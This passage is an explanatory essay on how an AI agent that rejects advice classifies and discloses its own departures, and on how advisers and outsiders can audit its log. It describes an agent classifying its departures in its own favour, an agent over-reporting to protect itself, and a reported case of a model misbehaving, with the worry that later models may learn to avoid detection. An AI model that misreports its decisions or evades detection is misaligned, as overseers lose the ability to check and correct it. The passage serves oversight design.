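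The hospital group can combine the rule with the agent's judgement by using the rule as a minimum and letting judgement only add to it. The agent justifies every departure above the cut-off or on the list, plus any other that it thinks the purchasing office would be surprised to discover. A limit of, say, 200 extra justifications a month keeps it from reporting everything to protect itself. If readers rate the extra justifications as no more useful than a random sample, the agent's judgement adds nothing and the group can drop them.

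### When the agent is the only classifier

An agent that nobody can overrule has the final say on which of its departures count. The classification then depends on the agent's honesty, and ordinary honesty may not be enough. An agent that has decided to reject advice is already convinced that it is right, so the departure may seem unremarkable to it.

To classify its own departures honestly, such an agent would have to judge them as someone who disagrees with it would. It would ask whether the adviser it rejected, or the people who bear the consequences, would want to know about the decision. It would treat doubtful cases as material, because an unnecessary justification takes almost no effort. It would also commit to a rule before it knew which decisions the rule would cover, record the exact question it put to each adviser along with the full answer, and count failing to ask as a departure.

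The advisers can check part of this themselves. If they keep their own copies of the questions and answers, they can see whether the agent quoted them correctly, asked something narrower than it later claimed, or stopped consulting them. They can also publish unrequested advice with a date by which the agent should act. Outsiders can then recognise a decision to do nothing, even if the agent never describes it as one.

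People, or AI models that the agent doesn't control, can apply the agent's published rule to a random sample of its log entries. Suppose they disagree with the agent on 32 of 100 entries. If the agent classified 16 of these lower than they did and 16 higher, the rule is probably vague. If it classified 30 lower and only 2 higher, the agent is favouring itself, whether or not it means to.

Close agreement would be less conclusive. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR might worry more if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders who see only what a powerful agent chooses to record have the same difficulty. They can check a stated price against the market, but if only the agent knows what else could have happened, they have no second figure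 to compare with its claim that a departure put very little at stake.
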